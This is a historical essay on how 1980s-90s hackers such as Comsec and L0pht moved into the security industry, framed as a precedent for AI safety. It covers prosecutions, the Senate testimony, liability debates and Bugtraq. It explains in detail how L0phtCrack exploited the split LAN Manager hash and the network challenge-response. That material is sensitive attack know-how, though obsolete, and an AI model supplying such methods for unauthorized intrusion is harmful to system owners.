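# How hackers became the cybersecurity industry, and how AI safety's path compares

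## Hackers and computer security before 1993

Computer security is the work of keeping computers and networks under their owners' control. Around 2020, analysts valued the industry that sells it at about $170 billion. In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman count underground hackers among the industry's most important builders. A hacker here is someone who explores and breaks computer security, legally or not. During the 1990s, people who had hacked out of curiosity and for status became consultants, corporate security staff and government contractors. AI safety, the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, has since moved from online forums into laboratory jobs. The hackers' move into the industry is one precedent for how such a change can affect a community of outsiders.

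In 1990, hackers seemed unlikely to become the cybersecurity industry. They were skilled, but the public had very little trust in them. A separate security trade had that trust and the contracts, and some of its best-known members wanted to keep hackers out.

### The underground

*Building Hacker Collective Identity One Text Phile at a Time* (2017), a study of the magazine Phrack, traces the word "hacker" to programmers of the 1950s and 1960s, mostly at universities and on government money, who helped to build ARPANet, the forerunner of the internet. Friedland (1985), in *Hackers Forever!*, explained that his computer magazine avoided the word because by then it had at least three conflicting definitions, from the committed programmer to the teenage vandal of the film *WarGames*. In *Confessions of a Hacker*, Garfinkel (1988) wrote that an editor at the New York Times had said the newspaper's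 lexicon defined a hacker as a computer enthusiast. Garfinkel pointed out that the newspaper used the word only for people who committed illegal acts.

Those people met on bulletin boards, computers that others could dial into by telephone to leave messages and files. Goerzen and Coleman describe hackers swapping tips there on breaking into different kinds of machines, and some joining secret groups that competed for control of more computers. System administrators often lurked on the same boards to learn how to defend their users, so hackers and administrators knew more about each other than newspaper coverage suggested.

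Callers used pseudonyms called handles and built reputations under them. One Boston hacker recalls in CyberScoop's *Phreaks and l33ts* that a board he first called in 1991 asked every user to invent a name never used on any other system, so that nobody brought an existing reputation. Hackers could also meet on distant boards. *The Digital Underground*, part of Bruce Sterling's book *The Hacker Crackdown*, says a hacker called Fry Guy met a member of the Legion of Doom, a notorious American group, on a chat board in Bonn that members of Germany's Chaos Computer Club also frequented.

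Two magazines, Phrack and 2600, gave hackers a shared literature. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that Phrack's name combines "hack" and "phreak", the term for someone who manipulates the telephone network, and that 2600's name comes from the 2600 Hz tone that put old telephone lines into operator mode. In 1986 Phrack published "The Conscience of a Hacker", an essay by a writer called The Mentor that became known as the Hacker Manifesto.

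Hackers judged each other by skill. The journalist Steven Levy had summarized an older "hacker ethic" in a list of principles, reprinted in Communications of the ACM, and one of them holds that people should judge hackers by their hacking and not by criteria such as degrees. The younger hackers who broke the law talked the same way. In *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems* (1990), Dorothy Denning, a security researcher at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, reported discussions with nine hackers aged 17 to 28. She had expected to talk hackers out of breaking in. One of the nine remembered coming home from a dull school day to a world where "you were judged only by your talent". Hackers formed study groups, specialized, wrote up what they learned and taught each other, which Denning called a private system of education.

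All the hackers she spoke with condemned malicious hacking, and one said he disabled the command that deletes files when he entered a new system. But they saw nothing wrong with breaking into many systems, using idle machines or copying system files in order to learn.

Denning did not claim that her study was scientific, and nine people willing to talk to a security professional were probably not a fair sample. In Sterling's account, Fry Guy posed as a manager to alter McDonald's records, gave his friends there raises and went on to credit card abuse. Still, Phrack published Denning's paper, which suggests that at least some of its readers found its description of hackers accurate.

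### Tiger teams, consultants and CERT

Attacking a computer to find its weaknesses was already respectable work when government analysts did it. Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, identifies the US Department of Defense as the driving force behind sophisticated penetration methods. Its analysts developed them by examining the security of the nation's time-sharing systems, which many people used at once. According to William & Mary, Hunt's university, his main evidence is a set of Defense Department technical studies going back to the early 1970s. American intelligence agencies eventually used the same techniques offensively.

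Groups commissioned to make such attacks were called tiger teams. *Project Spaceman*, a history of early British computer security, describes tiger teams attacking the ICL mainframes that MI5 (the domestic security service) and other British agencies were installing. The program ran for two years, and a severe shortage of experts pushed the government toward outsourcing some of the work to the manufacturer, ICL. There was also a civilian market. The Los Angeles Times article *More Need for Security* profiled a consultancy that had specialized in computer security since 1969 and by 1985 served more than 600 clients.

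In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, ran through the internet. A court later convicted Robert Morris Jr. of launching it. *Hacker Tradecraft*, an unsigned online history, links the worm to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT issued advisories about security flaws and helped sites that intruders had broken into. Hackers would argue with CERT more than with any other institution in the following decade.

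Richard Pethia of CERT told Denning that his team seldom saw malicious damage from hackers. But an administrator who found an intruder couldn't be sure the system was unharmed, so CERT advised reloading the system software from secure backups and changing every password in case the intruder had left a hidden way back in. The system's owner had to pay for this work even if the intruder had changed nothing.

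### One unlocked account

In one case from Denning's interviews, a hacker had found that a privileged account, one with special powers over the system, had no password.

The missing password is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Here the exploit is connecting to the machine and typing the account's name, though most exploits require much more. If a tiger team hired by the owner gets in this way, the same keystrokes are part of a penetration test, an attack the owner permits in order to find weaknesses. Holt (2005), in *Hacks, Cracks, and Crime*, a criminology dissertation on hacker subculture, also draws the legal line at permission, treating hacking as a crime only when it is unauthorized.

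Hackers are classified as white, black or gray hats by how their work relates to the law. A white hat works within the law, for example by logging in to an account because the system's owner asked for a test, then writing a report. A black hat works outside the law and uses the account to copy files for sale, or keeps the access secret in order to return. A gray hat works at the edge of the law, logging in uninvited, changing nothing and telling the system manager, which also means confessing to the break-in.

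Denning's hacker wanted a way to pass his discovery to a responsible source and get credit for it. But he expected the people he told to go to the Secret Service or the FBI, and he thought the finder would face "some crazy charge".

The hat labels spread during the 1990s, so applying them to the 1980s is a convenience, and they have never had one fixed meaning. Holt's white hats may enter systems without authorization if the security industry benefits, and his gray hats are people whose motives are unclear or shifting, so his labels describe intention as much as permission. Hostile hackers had their own definition. In *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise*, by Slayton, Muller and colleagues (2024), Goerzen cites an underground text file that defines a white hat as anyone who helps the security industry, for instance by posting bugs. The respectable meaning eventually became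 standard. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023), for example, uses "penetration-testers" and "white-hat hackers" as two names for the same specialists.

### The crackdown and the hiring question

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which *Hacker Tradecraft* dates to 1986, made unauthorized access to computers a crime. Denning notes that California and other states also broadened their early computer crime laws to cover break-ins without malice. She cites two scholars who suspected that the film *WarGames* and press coverage of a group called the 414s had prompted the change. A person could now get a criminal record just for entering a system, which mattered a great deal for employment.

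The prosecutions peaked around 1990. In Operation Sun Devil, a two-year investigation, agents seized about 40 personal computers and 23,000 disks. In another case, a hacker had copied a text file about the 911 emergency service from the telephone company BellSouth. Craig Neidorf, an editor of Phrack, faced up to 31 years in prison for handling and publishing the file, and a new indictment raised the maximum to 65 years. The press had run false headlines saying that hackers were inside the 911 system itself. Neidorf's trial opened on July 23, 1990, and four days later the government dropped all charges. According to Darknet Diaries, a podcast on hacking, the case sparked the creation of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

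Against this background, hiring a hacker looked reckless. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford urged people to boycott any company that employed a convicted hacker in security, saying such a hire was "like having a known arsonist install a fire alarm". He also argued that although breaking into computers might once have been a way into the field, times had changed, and it didn't give anyone an adequate grounding in computer science or engineering.

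Denning thought the arson comparison failed because people could be convicted of computer crimes without destroying anything. She added that several respected colleagues admitted to past break-ins, and that one of them, Brian Reid, often got calls to help catch intruders because of that experience. She also cited Baird Info-Systems Safeguards, a consulting firm, which reported that it had used hackers on several assignments and that they had performed outstandingly without betraying a client. The firm was vouching for its own staff, so its report proves little more than that someone had tried using hackers. Denning concluded only that employers should not ban everyone with a conviction, and should weigh each candidate's competence and character.

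Several hackers told her they would like to do the same work legally and for pay. She asked some of them about a scheme in which hackers who broke into a system would leave a calling card with their name, telephone number and method, and would earn recognition and points for each vulnerability. Most were interested, though one, who was supporting himself, said he would prefer money. Companies later set up similar schemes called bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

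Some hackers went into the security business on their own initiative. In June 1991 a press release from Comsec (1991), a new consultancy in Houston, announced a full range of security services for private industry, with a staff drawn mainly from the Legion of Doom. Its key specialists were three former members, Scott Chasin, Chris Goggans and Ken Shulman. TIME's *After You've Beat 'Em -- Join 'Em* (1991) reported the group's claim that 80 percent of its attempts to penetrate networks had succeeded, though outsiders could not check the figure.

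Comsec advertised its partners' past as hackers, but that past also exposed the firm to criticism. A trade-press profile reprinted in Phrack observed that most reformed hackers kept a low profile, whereas Goggans was still associated with his old handle, Erik Bloodaxe, and it questioned whether the partners were attempting something futile. Within months, Abernathy's *Ex-Hackers' Tactics Attracting Criticism*, in the Houston Chronicle, reported that a technology executive was accusing the firm of returning to underground methods. Chasin acknowledged that he and his colleagues had surveyed competing firms, but Comsec called the complaint an attempt by competitors to discredit it. The partners said they had already won several significant contracts, so their past evidently did not deter every client.

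### What it would take to become a profession

To distinguish a profession from other paid work, sociologists usually look for control over the field that keeps outsiders from simply taking it up, credentials that follow recognized training, and a code of conduct that members can be held to. The strongest cases, such as medicine and law, also require a license from the state.

Hackers in 1990 had hardly any of this. Tiger teams, consultancies and CERT already did the security work. The underground rejected credentials on principle, and its unwritten code allowed breaking into computers without permission, which the law and most security professionals condemned. Denning advised employers to judge each hacker individually, which assumes that no licensing body would do it for them. Slayton and colleagues offer a looser test, which treats expertise as a relationship rather than a possession.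 In their view, experts have authority when they can persuade powerful people that they have special knowledge and skill. By that test, Comsec's partners still had most of the persuading to do, however much they knew.

In their 2022 report *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman argue that two efforts during the 1990s made hackers employable. The first was full disclosure, the practice of publishing the technical details of vulnerabilities for anyone to read, which let hackers present their knowledge of how to break into systems as research. In the second, hackers remade their public image through stunts, work with journalists, and labels such as "white hat" and "black hat", which let them declare how far they were willing to work within the law.

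The evidence consists of dozens of interviews and archival material. The archives matter because people who made a career of hacking have a motive to remember that career as earned. A security practitioner who was present for much of the period wrote in *Wearing Many Hats*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that the report captured the history very well. His one correction was that the cypherpunks, encryption activists who overlapped substantially with the hacker scene, were already working against surveillance in the mid-1990s, earlier than the report suggests.

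Demand is a harder problem, because employers short of skilled people might have hired hackers anyway. The dotcom boom, fear of the Y2K date bug and then the attacks of September 11, 2001 brought a lot of money into security. Goerzen and Coleman acknowledge this in *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridgment of the report. They argue that hackers could profit from the money because they had already laid the foundation, and that without this work it is "not clear" that anyone would have treated them as credible experts. They are right to be cautious, since interviews and archives can establish what hackers did to win trust, but not how many would have found jobs without it.

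Ulrich, Müller and Flowers (2023), in *The Professionalization of Hackers*, reviewed the historical literature and analyzed 30 years of underground hacker communication, sorting it into themes and following those themes over time. Words written at the time are less exposed to hindsight than interviews, but they leave out hackers who didn't write. The study found three waves, in which hacking came to include first learning and creativity, then intrusion and crime, and finally politics and cyberwarfare. It also found a paradox in which society treats underground hacking as a crime while companies and states draw on it for innovation, security and cyberwarfare. From the themes, the study derived six contrasting personas of information systems professionals to show how the underground's knowledge and creative practices enter paid work. The personas don't show how many hackers went on to such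 jobs.

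## L0pht, from a Boston loft to the Senate and a consultancy

L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a group of Boston hackers, took about eight years to move from the underground into consulting, a move Comsec's founders tried to make in one step. L0pht began in 1992 as shared storage space. By 2000 its members had published security research, sold a password cracker, testified before the US Senate and joined a venture-funded consultancy.

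Most of the group's private history comes from its members' memories. Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025) is part of a four-part oral history first published in 2018, and Timberg (2015), in *A Disaster Foretold*, interviewed many of the same people for the Washington Post. The members were recalling events from a decade or two earlier, and some of what they say can't be right. Space Rogue, for example, remembers 20,000 visitors a day to the group's website in 1991 or 1992, when the group barely existed and hardly anyone had a web browser. The documents that L0pht and the Senate produced at the time are more reliable, though they don't always show whether the hackers' claims were true.

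### Shared rent and day jobs

Count Zero told Decipher that he and his friend Brian Oblivion had filled their homes with old computers and radio gear while their wives made hats in the same rooms. The two couples rented a loft around the corner, in Boston's South End, for both hobbies. Two more hackers, Golgo 13 and White Knight, stored equipment there and helped with the rent. The hat business later closed, which freed half the floor, and the founders invited Space Rogue, Weld Pond and Kingpin to take it. When Space Rogue asked whom to make his check out to, he was put in charge of the bills.

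The members knew each other from Boston bulletin boards, where reputation decided who got in. To get access to Brian Oblivion's private board, which held more technical files, Weld Pond had to meet him in person and show that he had skills to contribute and some standing among hackers. Kingpin joined in 1992, the year of his arrest, while he was still in high school. He told Fisher (2018), in *Microsoft Was Freaking Out*, that his parents paid his rent of about $50 a month because they thought the group was good for him. A full desk cost $100, according to Timberg.

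Much of the equipment came from flea markets and dumpsters, including a VAX computer in two cabinets, each the size of a washing machine. Katie Moussouris, a younger hacker from the same bulletin board, remembers that this junk made an impression on visiting officials. They had assumed that most attackers couldn't afford the equipment needed to find security holes, and they learned at the loft that this was wrong.

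L0pht's members also had day jobs. Weld Pond wrote software for Lotus, Space Rogue and two others worked at the computer store CompUSA, and several members worked at BBN, the company that had helped build the ARPANET. Silicosis, a later member, says that about half the group worked at BBN at some point, and that they found many vulnerabilities while looking after the company's security. Members kept their handles partly because they feared being fired, and partly because a handle made it harder for an embarrassed vendor to sue.

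At first the hackers shared what they found only with each other. After the monthly meeting of 2600 readers, the more technical ones went to a bar, where anyone who brought a new exploit drank free. Later L0pht's members began posting advisories on the group's website, because reports to vendors' official addresses seemed to disappear, while a public notice reached journalists and then the vendor. Criminals could read the notices too, but Timberg found the members unapologetic, since they assumed others already knew about the flaws.

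Mudge, who joined through White Knight, wanted the members to work together on computer security rather than just share a room. The group, which had no investors yet, moved to a larger space in Watertown, outside Boston. Count Zero, one of its founders, did not go with it. He was doing neuroscience research at a hospital and had preferred L0pht as an anarchic club with no clear purpose.

L0pht's income at this point was small. Members sold T-shirts, refurbished hardware, kits for decoding pager messages, and ten-dollar accounts on their server. Space Rogue gathered links to security stories every weekday morning for a site called the Hacker News Network, which carried advertising so that L0pht's main site didn't have to. The product that made money was a program for cracking Windows passwords.

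### How L0phtCrack worked

A carefully designed computer stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the hashes can still guess passwords by hashing candidates until one matches. A long password is safe only because there are too many candidates to try.

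Windows NT, Microsoft's system for businesses, kept two hashes of each password. The newer one preserved upper and lower case. The older, from a product called LAN Manager, was there so that older machines could still connect. In April 1997 Mudge and Weld (1997), in *L0pht Advisory*, set out how Windows computed the older hash:

1. It converted the password to capitals.
2. It padded the password with empty characters to a length of 14, or cut it off there.
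3. It split the result into two halves of 7.
4. It turned each half into a key for DES, a standard cipher, and used each key to encrypt the same fixed value.
5. It placed the two results side by side.

An attacker could solve each half separately because the last two steps didn't mix them. With only letters and digits, the number of full-length candidates is as follows.

| Password to search for | Candidates |
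|---|---|
| One half of 7, capitals and digits (36 characters) | 36⁷ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| One half of 7, both cases and digits (62 characters) | 62⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹² |
| Unsplit password of 14, capitals and digits | 36¹⁴ ≈ 6.1 × 10²¹ |
| Unsplit password of 14, both cases and digits | 62¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Splitting the password weakened it far more than converting it to capitals did. The conversion makes a password about 2,000 times easier to guess, and splitting it then makes it easier by another factor of 78 billion. The attacker doesn't need separate guesses for the two halves, because the program can check each seven-character guess against both. Once L0phtCrack had the password in capitals, it tried the possible combinations of upper and lower case against the newer hash, which takes at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, more guesses for a password of 14 letters.

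In July 1997, Mudge released L0phtCrack 1.5 with notes that used the password "take2asp1r1n" as an example (Mudge, 1997, *L0phtcrack 1.5 Lanman / NT password hash cracker*). It looks strong because it has 12 characters and mixes letters with digits. Windows converted it to capitals and split it into TAKE2AS and P1R1N, and Mudge estimated that a single Pentium Pro computer would find it in about seven days. He put a full search of capitals and digits at 80,603,140,212 guesses, slightly more than 36⁷ because the figure includes shorter passwords, and estimated that it would take about ten and a half days at worst.

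L0pht's timings don't agree well, but they are all in days. The April advisory reported a little over three days for a slightly larger set of characters on a slower machine. At the roughly 89,000 guesses a second implied by the July notes, trying the 1.2 × 10²⁵ candidates in the last row of the table would take more than four trillion years.

Windows password hashing had two more flaws. It didn't add a salt, a random value that makes the hashes of identical passwords differ, so an attacker could hash a guess once and check it against every user on the network. And any password of seven characters or fewer had an empty second half, which always produced the same hash, so an attacker could easily see which passwords were short.

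Most people's passwords didn't require a full search. According to L0pht's manual for version 2.5, the program first tried every word in a dictionary, then the same words with a couple of digits or symbols on the end, such as "BOGUS11", and only then every possible combination.

An attacker usually needed an administrator's rights to copy the stored hashes, but version 1.5 could also work from recorded network traffic, which users had to capture with a separate program. When a user logged in remotely, the server sent a random eight-byte challenge, and the user's machine encrypted it with the password's hash to prove that the password was correct. The machine first padded the 16-byte hash with five bytes of zeros and split the result into three seven-byte keys. The third key therefore had only two unknown bytes, or 65,536 possibilities, and testing them showed almost immediately whether the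 password was longer than seven characters. The rest of the attack went much as before.

The newer hash gave no protection here because Windows also sent a response based on the old one. Microsoft had issued a fix that turned off the old response, but Mudge pointed out that this cut off machines running Windows 95, which almost every customer had. He published this analysis on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security flaws. Five days later David Wagner, an academic researcher at Berkeley, replied to the pseudonymous hacker as a colleague. In *Re: Windows NT rantings from the L0pht* (1997), he thanked Mudge for the thorough explanation and described slightly stronger attacks.

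The program could break into networks as easily as it could test them. In the April advisory, L0pht acknowledged this, said in capitals that it was not the intended use, and declined responsibility for misuse. L0pht gave the program away to private users and asked companies and governments for $50 after a trial week. Mudge later told Fisher that the price had been about twenty dollars, but the 1997 license is the more reliable source. Timberg reports that the members raised the price to $150 and then $500 after seeing what consultants charged to test passwords. One of the buyers was the GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress. By the end of the year, the trade press was covering the program. Lange (1997), in *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*, called its makers "sophisticated hackers" and quoted Mudge's warning to companies that their networks were in trouble.

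### Seven hackers before the Senate

Nobody in the group seems sure how L0pht came to be invited to testify. Weld Pond has heard that Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, recommended the group to Senator Fred Thompson's staff. Mudge told Decipher that he turned down several approaches because the other members distrusted the government, then agreed once officials told him what message they wanted to send and what the questions would be. If he remembers correctly, the hearing took complacent officials by surprise less than it appeared to on television.

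The hackers agreed among themselves to buy suits, but they insisted on using their handles. Thompson told the audience this was because their work was sensitive, and said he hoped his grandchildren wouldn't ask him who his witnesses had been. Space Rogue later decided that the FBI must have checked their identities beforehand and that the handles were for show.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' hearing record, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), lists seven L0pht witnesses on May 19, 1998. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Congress had already examined particular computer security problems, but this was its first hearing on the subject as a whole. People often describe it less precisely as the first congressional hearing on cybersecurity.

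In the hearing's most famous exchange, Thompson asked whether the seven L0pht members could make the internet unusable for the entire nation within 30 minutes. Mudge said yes, and added, "Actually, one of us with just a few packets." He explained that old protocols made it easy to cut the big network providers off from each other, and that engineers would need a few days to work out what was happening.

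L0pht did not demonstrate the attack, and its members disagree about how dangerous it still was. Space Rogue says the attack used a flaw Mudge had found in BGP, the protocol networks use to share where traffic should be sent, and that equipment makers had already fixed the flaw. But Mudge told Senator Joseph Lieberman at the hearing that providers could stop that particular attack and chose not to, because inspecting each packet would slow their networks and cost them money. Both accounts could be true if a fix existed and the providers hadn't applied it. Mudge also said there were dozens of ways to do the same thing. The claim was probably plausible for 1998, but the public had to take L0pht's word for it.

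Stronger evidence supported the general warning. At the end of the session, Thompson released the results of the GAO's penetration tests at the State Department. The testers had worked under agreed rules, in the department's headquarters between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., with monitors watching. They still reached travel arrangements, email and personnel information, mostly undetected, and found a user name and password taped to a computer. The GAO also found that Federal Aviation Administration officials had analyzed the risks for only 3 of 90 air traffic control systems.

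L0pht's written statement attacked the established security consultants, who were its future competitors. It said the group had tested one large auditing firm, reached its financial systems within a day, controlled every shared machine on its network a week later, and then watched the firm leave the holes open. It also said a second firm had declared the systems of one member's employer secure, but L0pht had tested the same machines and copied sensitive data from them. The statement named neither firm, so nobody could check the stories. They were good advertising, but they also made the fair point that clients without their own experts couldn't tell a competent test from a useless one.

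Senator John Glenn asked whether L0pht was a business or a club. Mudge replied that they all had day jobs, paid for their own equipment and took consulting work when money ran short. Glenn told them, "I look at you guys as the white hats in this whole thing." The group usually called itself gray hat, and Glenn, who had read only its testimony and met a couple of its members, was judging its motives more than its methods. But he had given hackers the respectable label on the record, eight years after the prosecution of Phrack's editor. Lieberman compared them to Rachel Carson, who had warned of environmental pollution in her writing, and to Paul Revere.

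The seven had closer ties to the institutions they criticized than their pseudonyms suggested. Weld Pond had spent more than ten years in commercial software. John Tan had worked in financial services for eight years and advised companies on security policy. Mudge said breaking into systems was his day job. He had recently trained staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and would soon do the same at the National Security Agency. He also recalls lecturing at the CIA and the Defense Department without pay. The senators heard from people who already worked in the industry and were unusually free to criticize it because they did so in their spare time and under other names.

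The written statement disclosed, however, that some members' employers had asked them not to publish certain problems, for fear of losing their standing with Microsoft.

### The demand for liability

The hackers said software was insecure because bad security cost vendors nothing. Mudge told the senators that selling insecure software was cheaper and easier and carried no liability, and that the government should hold companies liable when their products failed. Kingpin compared software with cars, whose makers have to answer for a defect in one vehicle out of thousands. Weld Pond compared it with bicycle locks. He said the maker of a $30 lock would pay up to $1,000 if a thief defeated it, but a company whose online shop failed because of insecure software got only an apology.

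The group turned this into proposals in a letter after the hearing. It argued that software buyers should not have to sign away basic commercial rights by opening the package, and that vendors should have a legal duty to tell customers about vulnerabilities. It also wanted an independent laboratory, with access to the source code, to test any software meant for public networks and retest it after every change, however small. This testing would have been enormously expensive, and L0pht had admitted in its own statement that few people had the skill to do it.

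L0pht's conduct as a vendor didn't help its case. The license for L0phtCrack, which predated the testimony by ten months, offered the program "as is", disclaimed every warranty and excluded liability for any damages. A handful of hackers selling a $50 tool could not have insured every buyer's network. Small companies and volunteers still raise the same objection to strict liability, and L0pht never said how the law should treat them.

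Senator Susan Collins asked Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified first, whether making Microsoft liable would give it a reason to care about security. He called liability a double-edged sword, because people who have to pay for a known problem may refuse to know about it. An Air Force colonel had once told him that the Air Force had no computer security problem, because admitting one would get the colonel into trouble. L0pht's proposed duty to notify customers would partly address this, but a vendor could still avoid looking for flaws it would have to report.

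Thompson thought new law might be unnecessary. Negligence, fraud and commercial law already existed, and he expected one massive lawsuit to settle the matter.

### From Cambridge Technology Partners to @stake

The members wanted L0pht to pay their salaries as well as its rent. A few consulting jobs brought in money, but not enough to pay everyone, so the members started looking for an investor or a buyer. One candidate was Cambridge Technology Partners, a local consulting company.

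Mudge doubted that the company understood what it was buying. He told Decipher that he proposed a full penetration test, including a physical break-in, as a demonstration. If the company didn't like the result, it would pay L0pht about five thousand dollars and keep the report. The company signed the legal agreements. Kingpin, who handled telephones, tried 1234 as the password on executives' voicemail and got into the mailbox of the vice president leading the negotiations.

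L0pht's members could now hear the company discuss its offers. They learned the highest offer the company would make and turned down anything lower. They also heard that the company had doubts about the two hardware specialists, Kingpin and Brian Oblivion, and that one executive had despaired of people who wanted a Winnebago full of surveillance equipment, which was on their list in homage to the film *Sneakers*. When L0pht presented its findings, the executives understood within minutes what had happened and never spoke to the group again.

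The members tell this as a funny story, and Mudge stresses that they had permission. They had permission to get in, but using a client's private messages to bargain against that client is not part of a penetration test. A modern testing firm that did this would have trouble finding another customer. Cambridge Technology Partners might also give a less lighthearted account.

L0pht did reach a deal with @stake, a consultancy that the investment firm Battery Ventures had helped found in 1999. Some of @stake's first technical staff came from Cambridge Technology Partners. L0pht joined in January 2000, and its members quit their day jobs. According to Timberg, the company was built largely on L0pht's fame and $10 million of venture capital. Weld Pond says the hackers felt safer because they respected some of the people there, including Dan Geer, a well-known security expert who had agreed to join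 if they did.

Mudge compared L0pht's choice to a garage band's. The band could stay famous on its own block, or accept promoters and a record label and bring a slightly watered-down message to many more people. Other hackers accused the group of selling out, and Weld Pond later agreed, saying "of course we were".

### Why research lost to consulting

Silicosis had hoped for a place where the group could do its research full time. Weld Pond now thinks this may have been wishful, because hardly anyone paid for research in 2000. L0pht had published its advisories about product flaws for everyone to read, and earned nothing directly from them. Companies did pay consultants by the hour to report on their own weaknesses, but they wanted those reports kept private. Microsoft, L0pht's favorite target, became one of @stake's biggest clients and required nondisclosure agreements.

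Hardware research was even harder to sell. Kingpin got a properly funded laboratory, but he says the company never found a way to make money from his work there.

L0pht's members had also worked for cautious employers in the 1990s, but L0pht was separate from those jobs, so they could publish some things there that an employer would never have put its name to. At @stake, their hobby became their job. They had more time for security work, but they now had clients to please and no separate place to discuss that work freely.

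Space Rogue lost his position first. The investors brought in managers who could do his administrative work, so he moved to marketing. They also disliked the word "hacker", so the Hacker News Network became the Security News Network. Soon afterwards the company fired him, took his laptop and escorted him out. By the time he got home, his L0pht accounts no longer worked. He told Timberg in 2015 that he still didn't understand why he was fired. In 2018 he told Decipher that the new chief executive had wanted to show who was in charge, which sounds like his own theory rather than something he had learned. Kingpin still apologizes to him because the others didn't fight the decision.

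Then the dot-com boom ended. The chief executive told Weld Pond to choose someone from L0pht to lay off, to balance cuts elsewhere, and Weld Pond chose Brian Oblivion, one of the founders. Mudge developed severe anxiety and disappeared from work. Space Rogue threatened to sue over wages and his share of the funding, and settled for enough to buy a car, pay his lawyer and put a deposit on an apartment. It's hard to know how much of this the merger caused, since the crash was also ruining companies that hadn't hired hackers.

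### Dan Geer and the end of @stake

Geer had become @stake's chief technology officer. In a study published in September 2003, he and several co-authors argued that Microsoft's dominance of the software industry was bad for security. According to Timberg, @stake then fired him. He learned of it from the company's press release, according to news reports at the time.

Timberg gives no explanation from @stake for the dismissal and no evidence that Microsoft asked for it, though the order of events fits the usual reading that the consultancy dismissed its most respected expert to please a client. @stake might also have dismissed an executive for publicly attacking a major client without consulting @stake, whether or not the client complained. That would still seriously limit what a security expert could say, but the pressure would come from the consultancy's own concern about losing income.

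L0pht had made Geer's argument before, in a 1998 letter to the Senate. The group warned that if everyone ran the same operating system, an adversary could disrupt most business and government computers with a single defect. It reported that all twelve of the leading PC makers it surveyed would install nothing but Windows. The hackers kept their jobs after sending the letter, but Geer, the chief technology officer of the company they later joined, lost his job in 2003 after publishing the argument.

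The security company Symantec bought what remained of @stake in 2004. Kingpin told Timberg that everything the group stood for had been "nibbled away little by little". Moussouris, who joined @stake after the merger, also grieves for the old purity of hacking, but says that selling hacking skills opened careers to many people.

L0pht member Weld Pond, whose real name is Chris Wysopal, founded Veracode in 2006 with Christien Rioux, the hacker Dildog, who had worked on later versions of L0phtCrack. Veracode examines companies' software for vulnerabilities, much like the testing laboratory L0pht had proposed to the Senate, except that customers choose to use it. Mudge, or Peiter Zatko, recovered and returned to BBN, then spent three years directing research at DARPA, a Pentagon agency, before moving to Google. Kingpin, or Joe Grand, designs hardware and prefers to work alone, which he attributes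 to what he saw at @stake. In 2015 most of the others still worked in computer security, and L0phtCrack was on sale again.

### What became of the liability demand

Hackers found it much easier to get careers than to make vendors liable. Thompson's massive lawsuit did not transform the industry. Microsoft made security its highest priority in 2002 because, according to Timberg, large customers had threatened to leave, and the work still took years to show results. This suggests that large enough buyers can push a vendor to act without a change in the law, but home users and small firms had no such leverage.

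In 2015 Thompson, by then out of Congress, told Timberg that internet security was a very difficult problem with no immediate political reward for solving it. Wysopal doubted that it could be left to business, and pointed out that the market hadn't stopped cities from burning down. In 2019 the National Security Archive found that manufacturers' reluctance to build in security had become endemic in the Internet of Things, the household and industrial devices that connect to networks.

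The European Union has gone further than the United States. In 2024 it adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which takes effect in stages and sets security requirements for most products that contain software or connect to a network. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities after the sale and tell affected users when attackers are exploiting one, which is close to the legal duty L0pht asked for in its letter. But they can assess most ordinary products themselves, so the act has no general equivalent of the independent laboratory.

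A new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for a defect even without being negligent. Member states must write the directive into national law. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which partly addresses the problem of volunteers. But it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, and doesn't cover businesses' lost trade. The owner of the broken online shop Weld Pond described would still have to rely on the contract with the vendor.

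## Bugtraq, Microsoft and the fight over publishing flaws

Vendors weren't liable for insecure software, so hackers who wanted a flaw fixed usually had to embarrass the vendor by publishing the details, a practice called full disclosure. They published mainly on a mailing list called Bugtraq, where potential employers could also see their work. But criminals could subscribe too, and in October 2001 a Microsoft manager accused the security community of arming them.

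### What CERT left out

Before Bugtraq, people who found a flaw usually told the vendor or CERT, the response team at Carnegie Mellon. CERT checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix existed. In his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) argued that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, because they could delay publication by not writing the fix. He said many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

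CERT's advisories were also short on detail. In November 1993 it issued one about xterm, the program that opens a terminal window on Unix machines. CERT said a flaw in xterm's logging function let anyone with an ordinary account take complete control of the machine. It explained how to check whether logging was available and recommended a new version that turned logging off by default, but it did not explain how the attack worked.

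Some administrators needed details of a flaw to decide how to respond to it. Hayes (1993), in *Xterm security hole*, wrote to Bugtraq from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where people used xterm's logging. He didn't understand exactly what the problem was, so he asked whether anyone had enough detail to tell if the whole mechanism had to be removed.

Scott Chasin, one of the former Legion of Doom members behind Comsec, had founded Bugtraq eleven days earlier, on November 5, 1993. The first message in its archive, from a hacker named Peter Shipley, was about the same CERT advisory. Goerzen and Coleman quote the first reply, in which a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked Shipley for giving him exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise".

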